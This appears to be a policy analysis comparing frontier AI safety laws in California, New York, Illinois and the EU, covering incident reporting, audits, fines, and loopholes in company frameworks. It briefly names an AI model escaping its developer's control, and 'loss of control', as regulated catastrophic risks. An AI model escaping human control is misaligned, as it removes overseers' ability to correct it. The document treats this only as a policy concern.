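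Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

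This minimum is far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The legal definition also covers dirty bombs, for which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold.

The law is much narrower on hacking. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack, even a billion-dollar loss might not count, because a human is overseeing the model. A wave of smaller attacks would not count either, since the damage must come from one incident, yet such a wave is the main danger that OpenAI's High cyber threshold is meant to address.

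The law excludes information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too. On this point, the law is stricter than the companies' clauses about marginal risk.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If thieves copied a model and kept it for later, the developer would not have to report it, even though an early warning would be most useful then. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on contractor traffic does not seem to qualify either, because no known harm followed.

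### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it close to California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way.

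New York gives companies much less time to report incidents. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a report within 72 hours of a company having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more evidence about safeguards without passing another law.

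Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and adds the first compulsory outside audits in the United States, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, let the auditor see unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

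The auditor must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. An auditor who asked which traffic passed through the classifiers might have found Anthropic's contractor gap. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds are strict enough.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice |
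|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Misuse harms named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Same as California | Same as California | The same weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California | Significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale; no number |
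| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Public documents | Framework; risk summary with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus audit report | Summaries, only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

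### The European approach

The AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires companies to reduce risk as well as describe how they handle it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most advanced models must test them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

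The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet these duties. A company that signs it must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For misuse, this list is more useful than California's because it covers models that make attacks easier, whether or not the attackers supervise the model. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI's main framework leaves out.

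For each of these four risks, the company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are weak or its safeguards fail. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups with roughly the capability of ten experienced hackers who have several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code's examples of insiders include senior researchers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover attacks by the employees with the most access, so it doesn't seem enough by itself to satisfy this part of the Code. The security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

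The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, which closes the gap in the American laws.

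The European Commission's AI Office gets each company's unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model, while the company publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk. California relies on published documents and collects only incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. A regulator with enough skilled staff could do more under Europe's system than under California's, but outside critics can do less. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people.

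### How a company could weaken its rules and still comply

Suppose a company's framework says it won't release a model if more than 1% of expert attacks get past the safeguards. In testing, 3% get past its new model's safeguards. On Monday, the company raises its limit to 5%. On Tuesday, it releases the model with an honest summary of the test. Three weeks later, it publishes the revised framework and explains that better monitoring makes the higher limit safe.

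This company seems to have complied with SB 53. It had a framework, followed the version in force, and published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law requires a justification but sets no standard for its quality. New York has the same rule. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might also find nothing to report.

The change would be harder to defend in Europe. Under the Code, the company would have to explain how the new limit kept the risk acceptable, and send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The company would still make the first judgement, but the Commission could decide that a 5% limit was too weak, because the AI Act itself requires the company to mitigate systemic risks.

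California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same company $600 million.

Under the state laws, a company can no longer weaken its legally required framework without telling the public. The laws also turn some disputes about broken promises, such as the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, into legal questions. But they give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to violate.

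Legislators have good reason not to set a maximum level of risk, since nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to enforce one. A law could still stop a company from loosening a threshold just as a model is about to fail it, as in the example. It could let companies tighten a threshold immediately but make them wait three months before using a looser one.

### One document or two

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and the European rules, while Google has kept a single document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, calls the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's choice.

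Separate documents have some advantages. Anthropic's main policy is about far larger catastrophes than California's law, so one set of thresholds might serve neither purpose well. A company may also make more ambitious voluntary promises if it can't be fined for falling short. The legal requirements can also add useful detail. For example, OpenAI promises in its compliance framework to record what would undermine its safety reasoning, which closely matches a requirement in the European Code.

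The drawback is that the main policy may lose legal force. SB 53 requires a company to follow its "frontier AI framework". If only the compliance document counts as that framework, the company could weaken its main policy without publishing a justification, or break a promise in it without violating the duty to comply. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this reading. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban would apply to a company that claimed to use safeguards it didn't have, but probably not to one that openly dropped its safeguards.

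Google avoids this uncertainty by having a single document, but its promises are so general that making them binding achieves less. Anthropic and OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty by listing which commitments in their main policies they consider legally binding.

### The federal inquiry

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but existing consumer protection law may cover some of the same conduct. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible violations. A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that either company broke the law.

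The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that misled customers about its safeguards could face action even if no catastrophe followed. This power might help enforce promises in documents the state laws don't cover. But consumer law is better suited to judging whether a company told the truth than whether its safeguards could stop a biological attack.

### What the companies propose

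In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for binding rules, written mainly for the US federal government. Large developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and certify each year that they had followed their frameworks. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue.

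In some ways, the proposal is stricter than Anthropic's policy. It would require every large developer to assess the risk of cyberattacks, for which Anthropic has no threshold, and to protect its systems against insiders. Developers would also have to report the theft of model weights even if no one had been harmed. But the proposal's four priority risks do not include chemical weapons, which Anthropic's policy covers.

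Independent evaluators would review each company's latest risk report and publish any disagreement. Anthropic also describes ways a government agency could block unsafe models. In one version, the agency could act if the company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the company, ban further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first and might not be allowed to rely on its own risk assessment.

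This would come much closer than SB 53 does to setting a required level of safety. Much would still depend on what "significant" meant and who chose the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Random assignment would probably improve safety more than another published report would, because companies could no longer choose their own evaluators.

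OpenAI's proposals emphasize capability limits shared by all developers more. In his November essay, Anthropic's chief executive also called for the government to have the power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed that plan as "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

The objection deserves an answer, since established developers can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than new ones can. Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses it by covering only companies that each year earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A new competitor would have time to grow before the rules applied. But a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt, and people could misuse its model just as easily.

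The Trump administration has preferred voluntary cooperation and has warned against "overly burdensome regulation", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As of July 2026, the administration had not challenged California's or New York's law, but the firm thought Illinois's might be more exposed to a challenge because it requires audits. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's proposal. Without that condition, a weak federal law could override the audit requirement before the first audit takes place.
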